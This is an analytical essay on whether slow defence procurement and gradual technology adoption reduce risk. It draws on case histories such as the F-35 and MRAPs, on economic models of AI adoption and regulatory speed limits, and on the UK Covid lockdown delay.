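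GAO warned early that F-35 production would start with almost all of a seven-year flight test programme still to come, but the Defense Department resisted its proposed limits on production, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Not the Right JSF Answer* reported. General David Heinz, who later ran the programme, told reporters that it had spent over $2 billion on computer design tools, so flight tests would be about "validation, not discovery", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. This hope was reasonable but proved wrong. In February 2012 Frank Kendall, then acting head of Pentagon acquisition, called the early start to production "acquisition malpractice", Breaking Defense's *F-35 Production Was Acquisition Malpractice* (2012) reported.

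The Pentagon's estimate of the cost to develop and buy the aircraft rose from $233 billion in 2001 to $396 billion in 2012 and $485 billion in 2023, without adjustment for inflation. GAO attributes the programme's early cost growth mainly to concurrency and inadequate knowledge. More recent increases come largely from Block 4, an upgrade to which the Pentagon has added features.

It is harder to say how much of the $163 billion cost increase came from concurrency. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons to Be Learned* cites a past GAO estimate that fixing aircraft after test discoveries would cost $1.7 billion, about 1% of the increase. But the estimate leaves out the cost of aircraft that are never repaired. In *$21 Billion Worth of F-35 Concurrency Orphans*, POGO, a group that investigates government waste, points to 108 early air force jets that might never reach full combat standard. It also says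 that the services would have nearly 800 aircraft built or on order before testing fully proved the design.

The department has since repeated the mistake with Block 4. The F-35 Joint Program Office (2024) told Congress that concurrency was the upgrade's "most critical challenge". Lockheed Martin delivered 110 aircraft in 2024, all of them late, by an average of 238 days. In fiscal 2025 the fleet could perform all its assigned missions only 25 per cent of the time, down from 38 per cent in 2021, according to Marine Corps Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026). Air force officials blamed that year's fall partly on new jets waiting for software, and also on scarce parts and corrosion.

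Even so, the F-35 may not have been the wrong aircraft to buy. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sing We Now of the F-35* reported that Kendall later called it "a remarkable product" and said it took so long because it was so complex. Few programmes have taken longer, but the Pentagon still committed itself too early, so it is hard to count the F-35 as a failure of either speed or slowness.

Plummer's own organisation, ARI, classes it as a failure of speed. ARI's *The New Iron Triangle* says that the Pentagon put speed and capability ahead of cost and arguably achieved none of the three. It also cites the Littoral Combat Ship, for which the navy bypassed the usual process and postponed early experiments. The navy began retiring the ships within ten years. But ARI doesn't treat speed itself as the problem, since it also praises Kessel Run, an air force software unit that delivered war-planning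 tools within months by building security checks into its daily work.

### What inertia did and did not stop

The Pentagon went ahead with all three bets. They are good evidence that it overcommits, and fair evidence that overcommitment is costly, but they don't show that inertia prevents it. Plummer would need examples of bad ideas that were abandoned because the process was slow, and he doesn't give any. There may be many, but they would be hard to find, because the Pentagon spends almost nothing on a proposal that a service's planners leave out of the five-year plan, and no official inquiry follows. Good ideas abandoned in the same way would be equally hard to find.

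Plummer's choice of cases also makes the record look worse than it is. A list of failures cannot show how often military revolutions fail, and some of his examples partly succeeded. His standard for failure would cover almost any reform, since he includes the precision-guided weapons of the 1990s, though he concedes that they helped air power, and AirLand Battle, a doctrine he calls one of the most successful in modern American history.

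Inertia also protects programmes once they are running. The Cipher Brief notes that forty-six states have a stake in F-35 work, which makes the aircraft very hard for Congress to cut. A new idea with no contracts lacks that political support. A slow system may therefore reject a cheap experiment but keep funding an expensive failure for twenty years because it cannot cancel it.

In all three cases, the damage depended heavily on how much the Pentagon had committed before it learned about the problems. The army converted its divisions before it had equipment for them, and the air force bought jets before testers had finished evaluating the design. With FCS, the government lost its development money but avoided a production bill several times larger. These cases support a rule against making large commitments before realistic tests. Following the rule sometimes takes years, but it doesn't require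 waiting for budget deadlines.

### Mine-resistant vehicles in Iraq

In Iraq, the Pentagon's slowness caused a different kind of harm. Roadside bombs caused 50 to 80 per cent of American deaths there from summer 2005 to spring 2008. All the main types of bomb had appeared by 2005. Troops asked for Mine Resistant Ambush Protected vehicles, or MRAPs, which sit higher off the ground and survive blasts better than ordinary vehicles. The Pentagon took more than two years to act on the request, according to Richard Danzig's *Driving in the Dark* (2011), a paper on military planning. Danzig, a former navy secretary, chaired the board of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, at the time of the paper.

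Some of the objections were technical, such as that a taller vehicle tips over more easily. But a National Defense University study that Danzig cites found a deeper reason for the resistance. MRAPs were useful mainly in wars like those in Iraq and Afghanistan, and service leaders hoped those wars would soon end. Danzig criticizes the department for taking two years to settle the objections while soldiers were dying, but he doesn't say whether the objections were right.

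Researchers disagree about how much the vehicles helped, so the number of deaths caused by the delay is uncertain. Pentagon officials credited the vehicles with saving thousands of lives. In *Foreign Affairs* in 2012, the economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan argued that MRAPs had not clearly reduced deaths more than medium-armoured vehicles that cost far less. Christopher Lamb and Sally Scudder replied in the same magazine that the MRAPs were worth the money. Commanders tend to send their best-protected vehicles to the most dangerous roads, so casualty figures can hide a real benefit. If Rohlfs and Sullivan are right, the delay harmed soldiers who had only light armour much more than those who already had medium armour.

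The timing also suggests that slow decision-making does not reliably favour good bets over bad ones. The Pentagon was putting off buying the MRAP, which troops in combat were asking for, while the army was still developing FCS vehicles that relied on information to make up for thin armour. The bureaucracy was slow to give up the FCS vehicles, which suited its own picture of future war.

### Accidents and loss of control

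The losses in Plummer's cases are mostly of money and readiness. These are serious, but a government can foresee that some projects will waste money, and it can cancel them. People who value slowness as a protection against unforeseen consequences are usually worried about other harms, such as a weapon that kills the wrong people or a technology that nobody can control once it has spread. A cheap piece of software can do more harm of this kind than a programme that wastes billions.

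*Machine Failing* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, looks at how procurement contributes to accidents. Military software projects usually follow a fixed sequence from requirements to design, coding, testing and use, called the waterfall model. Operators often see the system only near the end, when changing the design costs too much. Ding cites a study of military aviation mishaps which found that designers make 70 to 90 per cent of safety-relevant decisions at the concept stage.

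The Patriot air defence system shows how this can go wrong. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to stop an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Its software lost precision when run for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but they didn't hurry to install it because they assumed no crew would run the computer for so long. An engineering psychologist who tested one early Patriot control screen thought an insect landing on it could change the settings. The army fielded the screen anyway, he recalled, because it had already spent so much money.

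Ding traces three other accidents to similar causes, including the 2017 collision of the USS John McCain with an oil tanker, in which ten sailors died. He contrasts them with Kessel Run's software, which its developers kept improving with users' help during the evacuation of Kabul in 2021. So few cases cannot establish how often each method fails, and Ding accepts that developing in a fixed sequence may suit hardware better. They do show that a long, orderly process can leave dangers undiscovered until the system is in combat. The process lacked early contact with the system's users, which more time alone would not have provided.

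In *Technology Roulette* (CNAS, 2018), Danzig argues that the United States can make itself less safe by trying to stay ahead of every rival in military technology. The country seeks superiority mainly to deter attack, but deterrence does not prevent accidents. Danzig argues that new technologies that are complex, opaque and constantly interacting will produce accidents, sabotage and effects that no designer intended. He therefore expects the American security establishment to sometimes "lose control of what it creates".

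The danger grows because other countries soon copy new inventions and may spend less on safety. A pathogen or computer virus that escapes from a rival's laboratory can do as much harm in America as one that escapes from an American laboratory. Danzig doubts that keeping a human in charge of each operation helps much, and expects it to help less over time. He also says that nobody can reliably estimate the risk, so his argument suggests that the danger grows but not by how much.

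This is a better reason for caution than anything in the history of the F-35, because the Pentagon could not end the harm by cancelling a contract. The tactical nuclear weapons of the 1950s are a fairly good example. The army expected a lasting advantage, but within a few years it faced a Soviet arsenal of the same kind.

But instead of slow budgeting, Danzig recommends that designers plan for failure from the start, because regaining control once a country depends on a technology is very expensive and may be impossible. He also wants the armed forces to shift some effort from preparing for attacks to planning for accidents, and rivals to agree on shared safety measures and ways of reporting trouble. A two-year wait for money accomplishes none of this unless somebody uses the time to do it. Delaying a purchase also limits copying less than delaying an invention does, and when the Pentagon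 buys a model that companies already sell, the technology has already spread.

### The forecasts behind slow procurement

Seven years earlier, in *Driving in the Dark*, Danzig had argued that slowness itself causes bad bets. Someone who orders a weapon for delivery in twelve years has to guess what wars, enemies and technologies will look like then and over the decades the weapon will serve. Such guesses are usually wrong. In an example Danzig takes from a US military planning document, a British strategist in 1900 would have worried about France. By 1910 France was an ally and Germany was the enemy. By 1920 Britain had beaten Germany and was in a naval race with its former allies, the United States and Japan.

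Danzig accepts that longer preparation helps when a threat is stable or changes predictably, as the Soviet threat largely did. It fails when the threat changes unpredictably, because planners end up prepared for conditions that no longer hold. The American M-1 tank, for example, was superb for fighting other tanks in central Germany, but it is too heavy for most bridges in poor countries.

Suppose, for illustration, that the main assumption behind a weapon has a 90 per cent chance of remaining true each year. The chance that it still holds is about 73 per cent (0.9³) after three years and about 28 per cent (0.9¹²) after twelve. Reviews during those twelve years can help only if they lead someone to change the design, and Danzig says that Pentagon procedures discourage such changes by requiring detailed specifications at the start.

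Danzig advises speeding up the process as a whole but delaying some of the choices within it. A programme might settle the shape of a ship early and choose its software as late as possible, when people know more about the software and the enemy. He would also build more equipment for short use, favour machines that can take on new jobs, and create a second, very fast procurement route for emergencies such as the roadside bombs. His model of adaptability is the B-52 bomber, "essentially a flying box" that the air force has used for weapons and missions its designers could not have imagined.

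Haste damaged both FCS and the F-35, but they don't refute him because neither had a short cycle. The army rushed its analysis for FCS and then planned to deliver brigades until 2025, so it made poor forecasts and depended on them for longer. The F-35's managers started production early, but development ran for more than two decades. In both cases the Pentagon cut the part of the schedule that would have produced information and kept most of the rest.

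Danzig's argument is weaker where a technology can do great harm the first time someone uses it. A short cycle lowers risk when mistakes are small and the Pentagon can correct them in the next version. This works well for drones, but the first version of a system that could start a war by mistake may do irreversible damage. A better forecast of the battlefield in three years' time would not prevent that.

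Plummer and Danzig both distrust plans built on confident predictions about future war, and both would put off some choices until people know more. But Plummer is grateful for inertia, while Danzig thinks it locks in old guesses about the future.

### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison of slow and fast programmes would have to start with proposals, including those that officials rejected or never funded. More examples of famous failures would not settle this disagreement, because programmes that survived long enough to become scandals are a small and unusual sample. For each proposal, researchers would need to record separately how long officials took to decide, how much money they committed before realistic tests, and how long delivery took, because a single programme can score very differently on each measure, as the F-35 would.

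Researchers would also have to compare similar technologies. Complex weapons take longer and go wrong more often, so slow programmes would look worse than fast ones even if delay did no harm. Urgent programmes tend to have powerful sponsors and a clear need, which can make speed look better than it is. Starting with proven technology, as the F-15EX did, can have the same effect.

Results are just as hard to measure. Wasted money is fairly easy to count, but a study would also need to count accidents, working machines, and the losses troops suffered with old equipment while they waited for new equipment. These are hard to combine into a single measure. Some bets are also never properly tested. The Pentomic division never fought a war, so even its harshest critics were judging it by exercises.

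Stopgap budgets may offer a way round some of these problems, because they delay new programmes for reasons that have little to do with each programme's quality. Researchers could compare programmes that were due to start under a stopgap with similar ones from years when Congress passed the budget on time. Later differences in cost, faults or usefulness would be some evidence of the effect of delay itself. Most of these delays last only a few months, however, so the results might not apply to a wait of several years.

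## When does economic theory favour adopting a technology slowly?

Case histories rarely show what would have happened if a government had moved faster or slower. Economists can study this with small mathematical models, changing one assumption at a time. The models can show under what conditions a delay would do more good than harm, though they cannot prove that any real delay did good. For transformative technologies, whether delay is worthwhile depends mostly on how people learn about the dangers and whether they can still withdraw the technology once they know.

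Learning by waiting happens as time passes, whether or not many people use the technology, as when researchers find a flaw in a system still in the laboratory. Learning by doing happens only through use, as when a drug's rare side effect appears after a million patients have taken it. A society has a reason to delay adoption if it can learn by waiting, but it will learn nothing during the delay if it can learn only by doing.

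### Learning by waiting

Most of the later models start from *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, published in its final form in 2024. In it, Acemoglu and Lensman model an economy of many sectors, where a planner who wants the best for society decides when each sector should switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, every sector that has switched suffers damage each year until it switches back, and some sectors never can. Their example is language models in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove even after the harm to learning was obvious.

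Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each quiet year is mildly good news. Let μ be the probability that the technology will cause a disaster, given that none has happened yet. Let λ be the yearly rate at which the disaster arrives if there is one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

The minus sign means the belief falls as long as nothing goes wrong. It falls faster when λ is high, because if a disaster usually comes early, going without one is stronger evidence that none is coming. The belief hardly changes when μ is close to 0 or 1, because the planner is already almost certain.

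Acemoglu and Lensman start μ at 20 per cent. This is twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they want to include lesser disasters. They set λ at 0.05, so that a disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 quiet years, the equation gives

μ = 0.2e⁻¹ / (0.2e⁻¹ + 0.8) ≈ 0.084

The chance of disaster has fallen from 20 per cent to about 8.4 per cent. Confidence grows slowly in this model, and even after 40 quiet years the chance is still about 3.3 per cent.

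The planner lets a sector switch when the gain from using the new technology this year exceeds the expected loss from being exposed to a disaster this year. The expected loss has three parts, which multiply together: the chance that the disaster arrives (μλ), the chance that the sector then cannot switch back (η), and the size of the loss if it cannot. Let Q_O and Q_N be a sector's yearly output with the old and the new technology, g_O and g_N their growth rates, and ρ the rate at which the planner discounts the future. Let D be the sector's yearly damage after a disaster, as a multiple of Q_N. If the new technology suits every sector equally well, the planner adopts it where

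Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (D − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

The square brackets contain everything a trapped sector loses from then on, which is the old technology's output plus the damage in excess of the new technology's output. Dividing by ρ − g converts these yearly losses, which grow at rate g, into a present value.

As years pass without a disaster, μ falls and the new technology pulls further ahead, so more sectors meet the condition and switch, starting with those that have the least potential for damage. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, half of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and yearly damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2 per cent a year and the discount rate is 4 per cent. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 per cent.

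### Why faster progress can call for slower adoption

Economic theory can favour adopting a better technology more slowly, for two reasons. First, a more capable system does more harm in the wrong hands. Second, most of the benefits of a fast-growing technology lie far in the future, so a delay of a few years forgoes only a small share of them.

If a sector's damage would be three times its output, being trapped costs it twice its output every year. At 2.6 per cent growth, the present value of that loss is 2/(0.04 − 0.026), or about 143 years of current output. At 3.8 per cent growth, it is 2/(0.04 − 0.038), or 1,000 years.

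The second figure is so large because the growth rate is only just below the discount rate. It has to be below, or the future would be infinitely valuable in the model, but as the gap between the two rates closes, the best level of adoption falls towards zero. The 60-year result therefore depends a good deal on the choice of discount rate. Acemoglu and Lensman call it a simple example and say that the true parameter values are hugely uncertain.

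Even in their example, faster progress brings some uses forward. With their figures, the condition implies that the faster-growing technology enters its first sectors after about 9 years and the slower-growing one after about 18. Adoption in safe sectors risks little damage, and the faster-growing technology soon offers them larger gains. The slower-growing technology overtakes it in adoption only after about 22 years, when the remaining sectors are more dangerous. If a sector's damage would be smaller than its output, faster growth always favours faster adoption there. But when the damage is uncertain, any chance that it is large lengthens the best delay.

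Firms left to themselves weigh the same gains but count only the damage they would bear. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with firms that bear the square root of the social damage, so if a sector does four units of damage, its firm bears two. In that example, firms would finish adopting the slower-growing technology about 13 years too early and the faster-growing one about 19 years too early. They may also adopt in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform, which would then be among the first to use it.

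A uniform tax on the technology would slow all firms but could not correct the order in which sectors adopt it. To do that, the government needs a different tax for each sector, or a "regulatory sandbox" that lets low-damage sectors adopt freely and makes high-damage ones wait until a set date. Either policy requires officials to know roughly which sectors the harm would occur in.

### Learning by doing

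In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the planner learns at the same rate whether everybody uses the technology or nobody does, which they accept is a simplification. A July 2023 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution gave three reasons why the case for speed might be stronger than their model implies. People may learn something from selective early adoption, rival nations may have worse safety procedures, and a central regulator may make the technology riskier, for example by pushing its development into forms that are harder to monitor.

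In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans models what happens if people learn about a technology's harms only by using it. In each of two periods, a planner chooses what share of the economy uses the technology, from 0 to 1. Each unit of use brings a benefit b. With probability μ the technology is harmful, and each unit then also does damage d, which is larger than b. If the technology is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals x, the share of the economy using it in that period, so full use is certain to reveal whether it is harmful. The planner values the second period at δ times the first, where δ is slightly below 1.

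Suppose that the planner can withdraw the technology after the first period. Full use then has an expected value of

(b − μd) + δ(1 − μ)b

The first bracket is the average result of the first period. The other term is the benefit of carrying on, which society gets only if the technology has proved safe. If it has proved harmful, the planner withdraws it, and the second period adds nothing. The total is above zero when

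μ < (1 + δ)b/(d + δb)

(The conference draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but the plus sign follows from the model.) Partial use is never best here, because information grows in proportion to use and nobody gets locked in.

If b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9, the planner should adopt fully when the chance of harm is below about 39 per cent. A planner who could learn nothing would adopt only below b/d, or 25 per cent. Between those figures, society should adopt even though it expects a loss in the first period, because what it learns is worth more than the loss. At a 20 per cent chance of harm, full adoption is clearly best.

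Now suppose that users can never give the technology up. A planner who discovers harm can still keep it out of the rest of the economy, a share of 1 − x, but cannot help those who already use it. If the planner allows full use in the second period unless harm has come to light, the expected value becomes

(x + δ)(b − μd) + δμ(d − b)x(1 − x)

The first part is the average result without any learning. The second part is the value of the information. The chance of discovering harm is μx, and the discovery saves the remaining 1 − x from a net loss of d − b per unit. Wider use is more likely to reveal the harm but leaves less of the economy to protect, so the product x(1 − x) is largest when exactly half the economy uses the technology. The best choice overall, where the slope of the expression is zero, is

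x = 1/2 + (b − μd)/[2δμ(d − b)]

With the same numbers and a 20 per cent chance of harm, this is 0.5 + 0.2/1.08, or about 69 per cent. Society should therefore adopt the technology fully if it can reverse the decision, but only in that share of the economy if it cannot. Even at a 26 per cent chance of harm, when the average use is expected to do slightly more harm than good, the best first step under irreversibility is still to let about 47 per cent of the economy use the technology.

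Gans then compares these planners with one who cannot learn. The table shows how the chance to learn changes the case for early use. An optimistic planner expects the benefits to exceed the damage on average, and a pessimistic one expects the opposite.

| Situation | Learning by doing | Learning by waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Use is reversible | Stronger case for early use | No change |
| Use is irreversible and the planner is optimistic | Weaker case | Weaker case |
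| Use is irreversible and the planner is pessimistic | Stronger case, unless the odds are very bad | No change |

Gans concludes that a pause may only postpone the discovery of harm, so it is not necessarily cautious. Trials before adoption work well for drugs and building materials, which behave much the same outside the laboratory as inside it. They work less well when the harm depends on how people respond. For example, generative AI might discourage students by making their work harder to assess, or it might give them better teaching, and a short trial could miss the longer-term effect.

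The model has only one planner, whereas real countries can watch each other. Each has a reason to let another adopt the technology first, and Gans expects the world to learn too little as a result.

Limited use is a middle course between full adoption and waiting. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator first decide whether an AI system can go straight to the public or needs testing in a sandbox. If it is tested, the regulator would use the results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for firms. Rapid progress makes AI more valuable, but it may not make today's expensive system a good long-term purchase, so a company can sensibly run small trials early and make large commitments late. Both proposals depend on the results of small trials still holding at full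 scale or for the next model.

### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

In practice, people learn about most technologies both as use grows and as time passes. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning in one model. A firm decides in each period how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale back down. Some dangers emerge only with both scale and time, such as a side effect that appears only after many people have used a product for years.

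The regulator in this model knows no more than the firm and usually less. It doesn't know how or how quickly the firm learns, or exactly what the firm wants. It knows only that the firm is at least as willing to take risks as society is, because the firm bears less of the harm or keeps more of the gains.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's answer is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how fast the firm may scale up, which the regulator moves as evidence arrives. To set the cap, the regulator works out what it would do if it ran the technology itself with only its own information. It chooses a scale ℓ for each period t to maximise

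E[Σ βᵗ⁻¹ V(μ, ℓ)], where ℓ can never fall from one period to the next

Here V is the payoff to society, μ is the current belief that the technology is beneficial (in the other two models it stood for the chance of harm), β discounts later periods, and E is the average over possible outcomes. The solution becomes a cap on the firm's scale. The firm may choose any scale up to the cap without charge but may not exceed it. Good news can raise the cap quickly, and bad news can stop it from rising.

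The first theorem states that this speed limit is robust, meaning that no other rule gives society a better result when each rule is judged by the kind of firm that would make its result worst. The proof begins with a firm that knows only what the regulator knows. With such a firm, no rule can do better than the regulator running the technology itself, so that result is the most any rule can guarantee. The harder step is to show that the speed limit always does at least as well. If the firm goes up to the limit, society gets what the regulator planned. If the firm stops short, it has probably had bad news or wants to wait for more information. Since the firm likes risk at least as much as society does, society would want to hold back too.

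A small example shows why the cap has to be strict. Suppose the next increase in scale brings society a gain of 1 if the technology is safe and a loss of 9 if it is harmful, and the firm bears only a third of the loss. Society should go ahead if the chance of harm is below 10 per cent, but the firm will go ahead if it is below 25 per cent. The firm will therefore stop on its own if it privately learns that the chance is 30 per cent, but if it learns that the chance is 20 per cent, it will continue unless something stops it.

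Koh and Sanguanmoo call this weak optimism in *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024). It arises naturally when disasters are rare and extreme, because each year without one makes the firm slightly more confident. They show that under some other rules, including a simple tax on each unit of development, there is no limit to how bad the outcome can be for society.

The second theorem is that, if the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only robust rule that is also time-consistent. A rule is time-consistent if the regulator never has reason to abandon it. At any later date, and whatever the firm has done, no other rule for the remaining periods would do at least as well in every case and better in some. Time consistency matters because firms that expect a regulator to change the rule will plan around the change. For example, rewarding firms for scaling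 up to the cap might give the same guarantee at the start, but the regulator would later want to drop the reward because it discourages firms from stopping early when they find a problem.

A rule with the best worst-case outcome may do worse on average than one designed for firms the regulator knows well. The guarantee also depends on the quality of the regulator's information, so a poorly informed regulator might set a very low cap and hold back a useful technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend the model beyond learning to cases where time also allows people to make a dangerous technology safer, through research or new institutions, and where this gets harder as the scale grows. An adaptive speed limit is still the best rule in these cases.

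### Jobs and the pace of change

Even a technology with no hidden dangers can spread too fast. Eduardo Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, holds the final amount of automation fixed and changes only how quickly the economy gets there. In the main scenario, AI eventually takes over 35 per cent of work, a tenth of which it already does at the start. Adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent of its final level on the slow path, and 4.4 years on the fast path.

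Workers who lose their jobs need retraining, and the economy can retrain only so many at once. The number who finish each year is

M = Z(1 − e^(−rU/Z))

where U is the number of displaced workers still waiting or retraining, Z is the most that the system can handle in a year, and r is the rate at which they would finish without any crowding. When the queue is short, M is close to rU and nobody holds anyone else up. When the queue is long, M cannot rise above Z, however many people join.

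Levy Yeyati sets Z, the share of the workforce the system can handle each year, at about 2.6 per cent, which equals the peak of job losses on the slow path. On the fast path, job losses peak at 8.75 per cent a year, more than three times as much. Workers wait longer, and those who finish tend to enter their new occupations at the same time, which lowers wages there. As a result, more people give up and turn to disability benefits or early retirement. The share of displaced workers who leave the labour force for good rises from 8 to 26 per cent, or from about 2.5 to about 8 per cent of the whole workforce.

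Faster adoption also brings higher productivity sooner. To justify the fast path, the technology must eventually raise labour productivity by a further 7.2 per cent if the measure is welfare, or 12 per cent if it is market output. The welfare figure is lower because welfare includes some value for the time of people who have stopped working. Levy Yeyati compares these figures with gains of 4.1 and 9.4 per cent, based on OECD estimates. Only the higher gain would be large enough to justify the fast path, and only if the measure is welfare.

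These results depend on some large guesses. Levy Yeyati admits that nobody has measured how many workers an economy can retrain in a year. If AI eventually took over 25 per cent of work instead of 35, the gain needed on the welfare measure would fall from 7.2 to 3.8 per cent.

Doubling retraining capacity would lower it to 3.4 per cent. Halving capacity would raise it to 9 per cent, but cutting capacity much further would lower it again, to 7.6 per cent, because many workers would give up even if adoption were slow. Slow adoption therefore does less good in a country that offers displaced workers almost no help. A government that wants to protect these workers can slow adoption or add retraining places, and adding places in time requires an early decision to fund them.

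Firms have little reason to take the queue into account. Levy Yeyati estimates that one extra job loss at the peak costs other workers in the queue the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings, compared with 0.46 years if it happens five years later. A firm that doesn't pay this cost may automate at the peak even when society would be better off if it waited.

### Slow adoption and slow decisions

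Each of the three models of learning assumes a planner who controls the pace of adoption from the start and responds promptly to evidence. Acemoglu and Lensman's planner reviews every sector continuously, and Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator revises its cap whenever it learns something. A slow government may not control the pace from the start or respond promptly, so the models can justify slow adoption without justifying slow decision-making.

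While a slow government deliberates, firms decide how fast to adopt the technology, and in Acemoglu and Lensman's model they adopt it too fast. A late limit cannot reverse this in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, where use of the technology never falls, so a cap of 1,000 machines would have no effect on 5,000 already in use.

A gatekeeper keeps control while it delays, but it probably won't produce the gradual adoption that the models favour. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example with the slower-growing technology, the safest sectors should start adopting after about 18 years and the most dangerous after about 43. A licensing system that approved nothing for 30 years would keep the technology out of the safest sectors for about 12 years too long. If it then approved everything at once, it would allow the technology into the most dangerous sectors about 13 years too soon.

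Slow responses to bad news can do even more damage. Suppose the chance of harm in Gans's example is 30 per cent. Full adoption then has an expected value of 0.43 if the government can withdraw the technology after the first period, and −0.38 if it cannot. Full adoption is better than none only if the government has at least a 47 per cent chance of withdrawing a harmful technology in time. Whether adoption can be reversed therefore depends on the government as well as on the technology.

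Politics can reduce that chance. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, starts from Gans's assumption that people learn through use and adds that a growing industry gains political power through money, employees who vote and perhaps a sympathetic public. The industry can use that power to block new rules, which adds a political cause to Collingridge's control dilemma. Callander cites the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 US elections. The argument is plausible, but Callander doesn't estimate how quickly an industry's influence grows, and some industries make enemies as they expand.

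A slow government also has to use the time it gains. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Li Gan (2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among serving customers, building stronger models and researching safety. The scenario's main numbers come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They include a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, which is far higher than most estimates, but the paper's comparison between two kinds of pause doesn't depend on that number alone.

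Gan considers two cases in which a company stops building stronger models for a year. If the company gives all its computing power to customers, it learns about safety at half the usual rate, and what it learns cuts the later danger by about 40 per cent. If it moves the computing power from capability research to safety research, it learns at more than twice the usual rate and cuts the danger by about 89 per cent. Slowing down without learning anything about safety would leave the danger of each advance unchanged and prolong exposure to the models already in use. Gan also points out that nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides, so a regulator has to choose a rule before knowing how much a year's delay will reduce the danger.

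The same problem affects speed limits. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) show that the cap should move only when the regulator's own beliefs change, which makes expert staff valuable. They use a fixed cap to approximate the short run, when firms learn faster than regulators can respond. If the regulator never catches up, the cap may block a good technology indefinitely, which they call "a different kind of tragedy". A cap that rises on a schedule has the opposite weakness, since it keeps rising after bad news unless somebody acts. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limits and how to monitor and enforce them.

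## How can delay itself add to risk?

A speed limit that nobody changes can block a good technology, but late decisions can also make a danger worse. Some harms grow while officials deliberate, and others stay the same size but threaten a society for longer. Slow growth may leave a country unwilling to pay for safety, and a long wait may end in a sudden change that nobody has prepared for. Each of these happens only under certain conditions, so delay does not always add to risk.

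### Harms that double

If a harm doubles every D days, waiting T days multiplies it by 2^(T/D). Suppose 100 people have an infection and the number of cases doubles every three and a half days. There will be 400 cases after one week, 1,600 after two and 6,400 after three. The first week adds 300 cases and the third adds 4,800, so officials who delayed for a week and saw little happen may badly underestimate how many cases another week will add.

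The same legislature could be fast enough for one problem and far too slow for another, depending on how long it takes to decide compared with how long the harm takes to double. During a two-year lag, a harm that doubles every ten years grows by about 15 per cent, but one that doubles every six months grows sixteenfold.

No harm doubles forever, since an epidemic runs out of people to infect and a product runs out of buyers. Many harms never double. If a factory releases the same amount of pollution each year, a rule that arrives two years late allows two more years of pollution. That may be serious, but each further year of delay adds no more harm than the last.

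The best-known recent estimate of the harm from a short delay comes from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report* (2025), which examines the main pandemic decisions of the UK's four governments. *Government failures in early pandemic response cost 23,000 lives, inquiry finds* (Tanner, 2025) reports the Inquiry's finding that if the first national lockdown had begun on 16 March 2020 instead of 23 March, deaths in England during the first wave, up to July, would have been 48 per cent lower, or about 23,000 fewer. These figures imply a first wave of about 48,000 deaths, so by this estimate the one-week delay multiplied deaths by about 1.9.

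Much of the delay came before anyone had a clear choice to debate. The Inquiry concluded that governments "failed to appreciate the scale of the threat" (Ireland, 2025, *Government response to COVID-19 was ‘too little too late’, inquiry concludes*). It also thought that earlier restrictions might have made the compulsory lockdown shorter or even unnecessary. If so, the delay led to more deaths and left the government with only its harshest option.

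The 23,000 figure comes from modelling by Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London. Nobody can observe what would have happened after an earlier lockdown, so modellers usually estimate from the real epidemic how much a lockdown slowed the spread, then run the model again with that slowdown starting sooner. The estimate of deaths prevented depends heavily on how much of the slowdown they attribute to the lockdown. If people were already avoiding each other out of fear, bringing the legal order forward by a week would have prevented fewer deaths.

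In February 2026, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson argued that the Inquiry had presented speculative modelling as settled fact (Johnston, *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, 2026). According to an article in UnHerd (2025), the Inquiry also ignored peer-reviewed research on whether lockdowns reduced deaths. The complaint about certainty is partly fair, because the report stated that an earlier lockdown "would have resulted in" fewer deaths, although the wording in RTHK's *UK Covid inquiry says lockdown delay cost 23,000 lives* (2025) includes the phrase "the evidence suggests".

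These criticisms weaken the exact number more than the basic point. While an epidemic is growing, any measure that reduces contact between people prevents more infections if it starts sooner. The estimate has more important limits. It stops in July, and some people who escaped infection that spring might have died in a later wave. The Inquiry was also judging an epidemic that we now know was severe. A government that acted this early on every warning would sometimes do serious harm in response to a false alarm, and the estimate leaves that harm out.

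### State risk and transition risk

Delay can also add to total risk when the yearly danger isn't growing. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk. State risk adds up for as long as the world stays in a given condition, as with the yearly chance of war between nuclear powers. Transition risk is danger the world faces once, when it passes from one condition to another, and its size depends on how well people have prepared. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) explains that Bostrom called this second kind "step risk" and that the philosopher Toby Ord later gave it the more common name.

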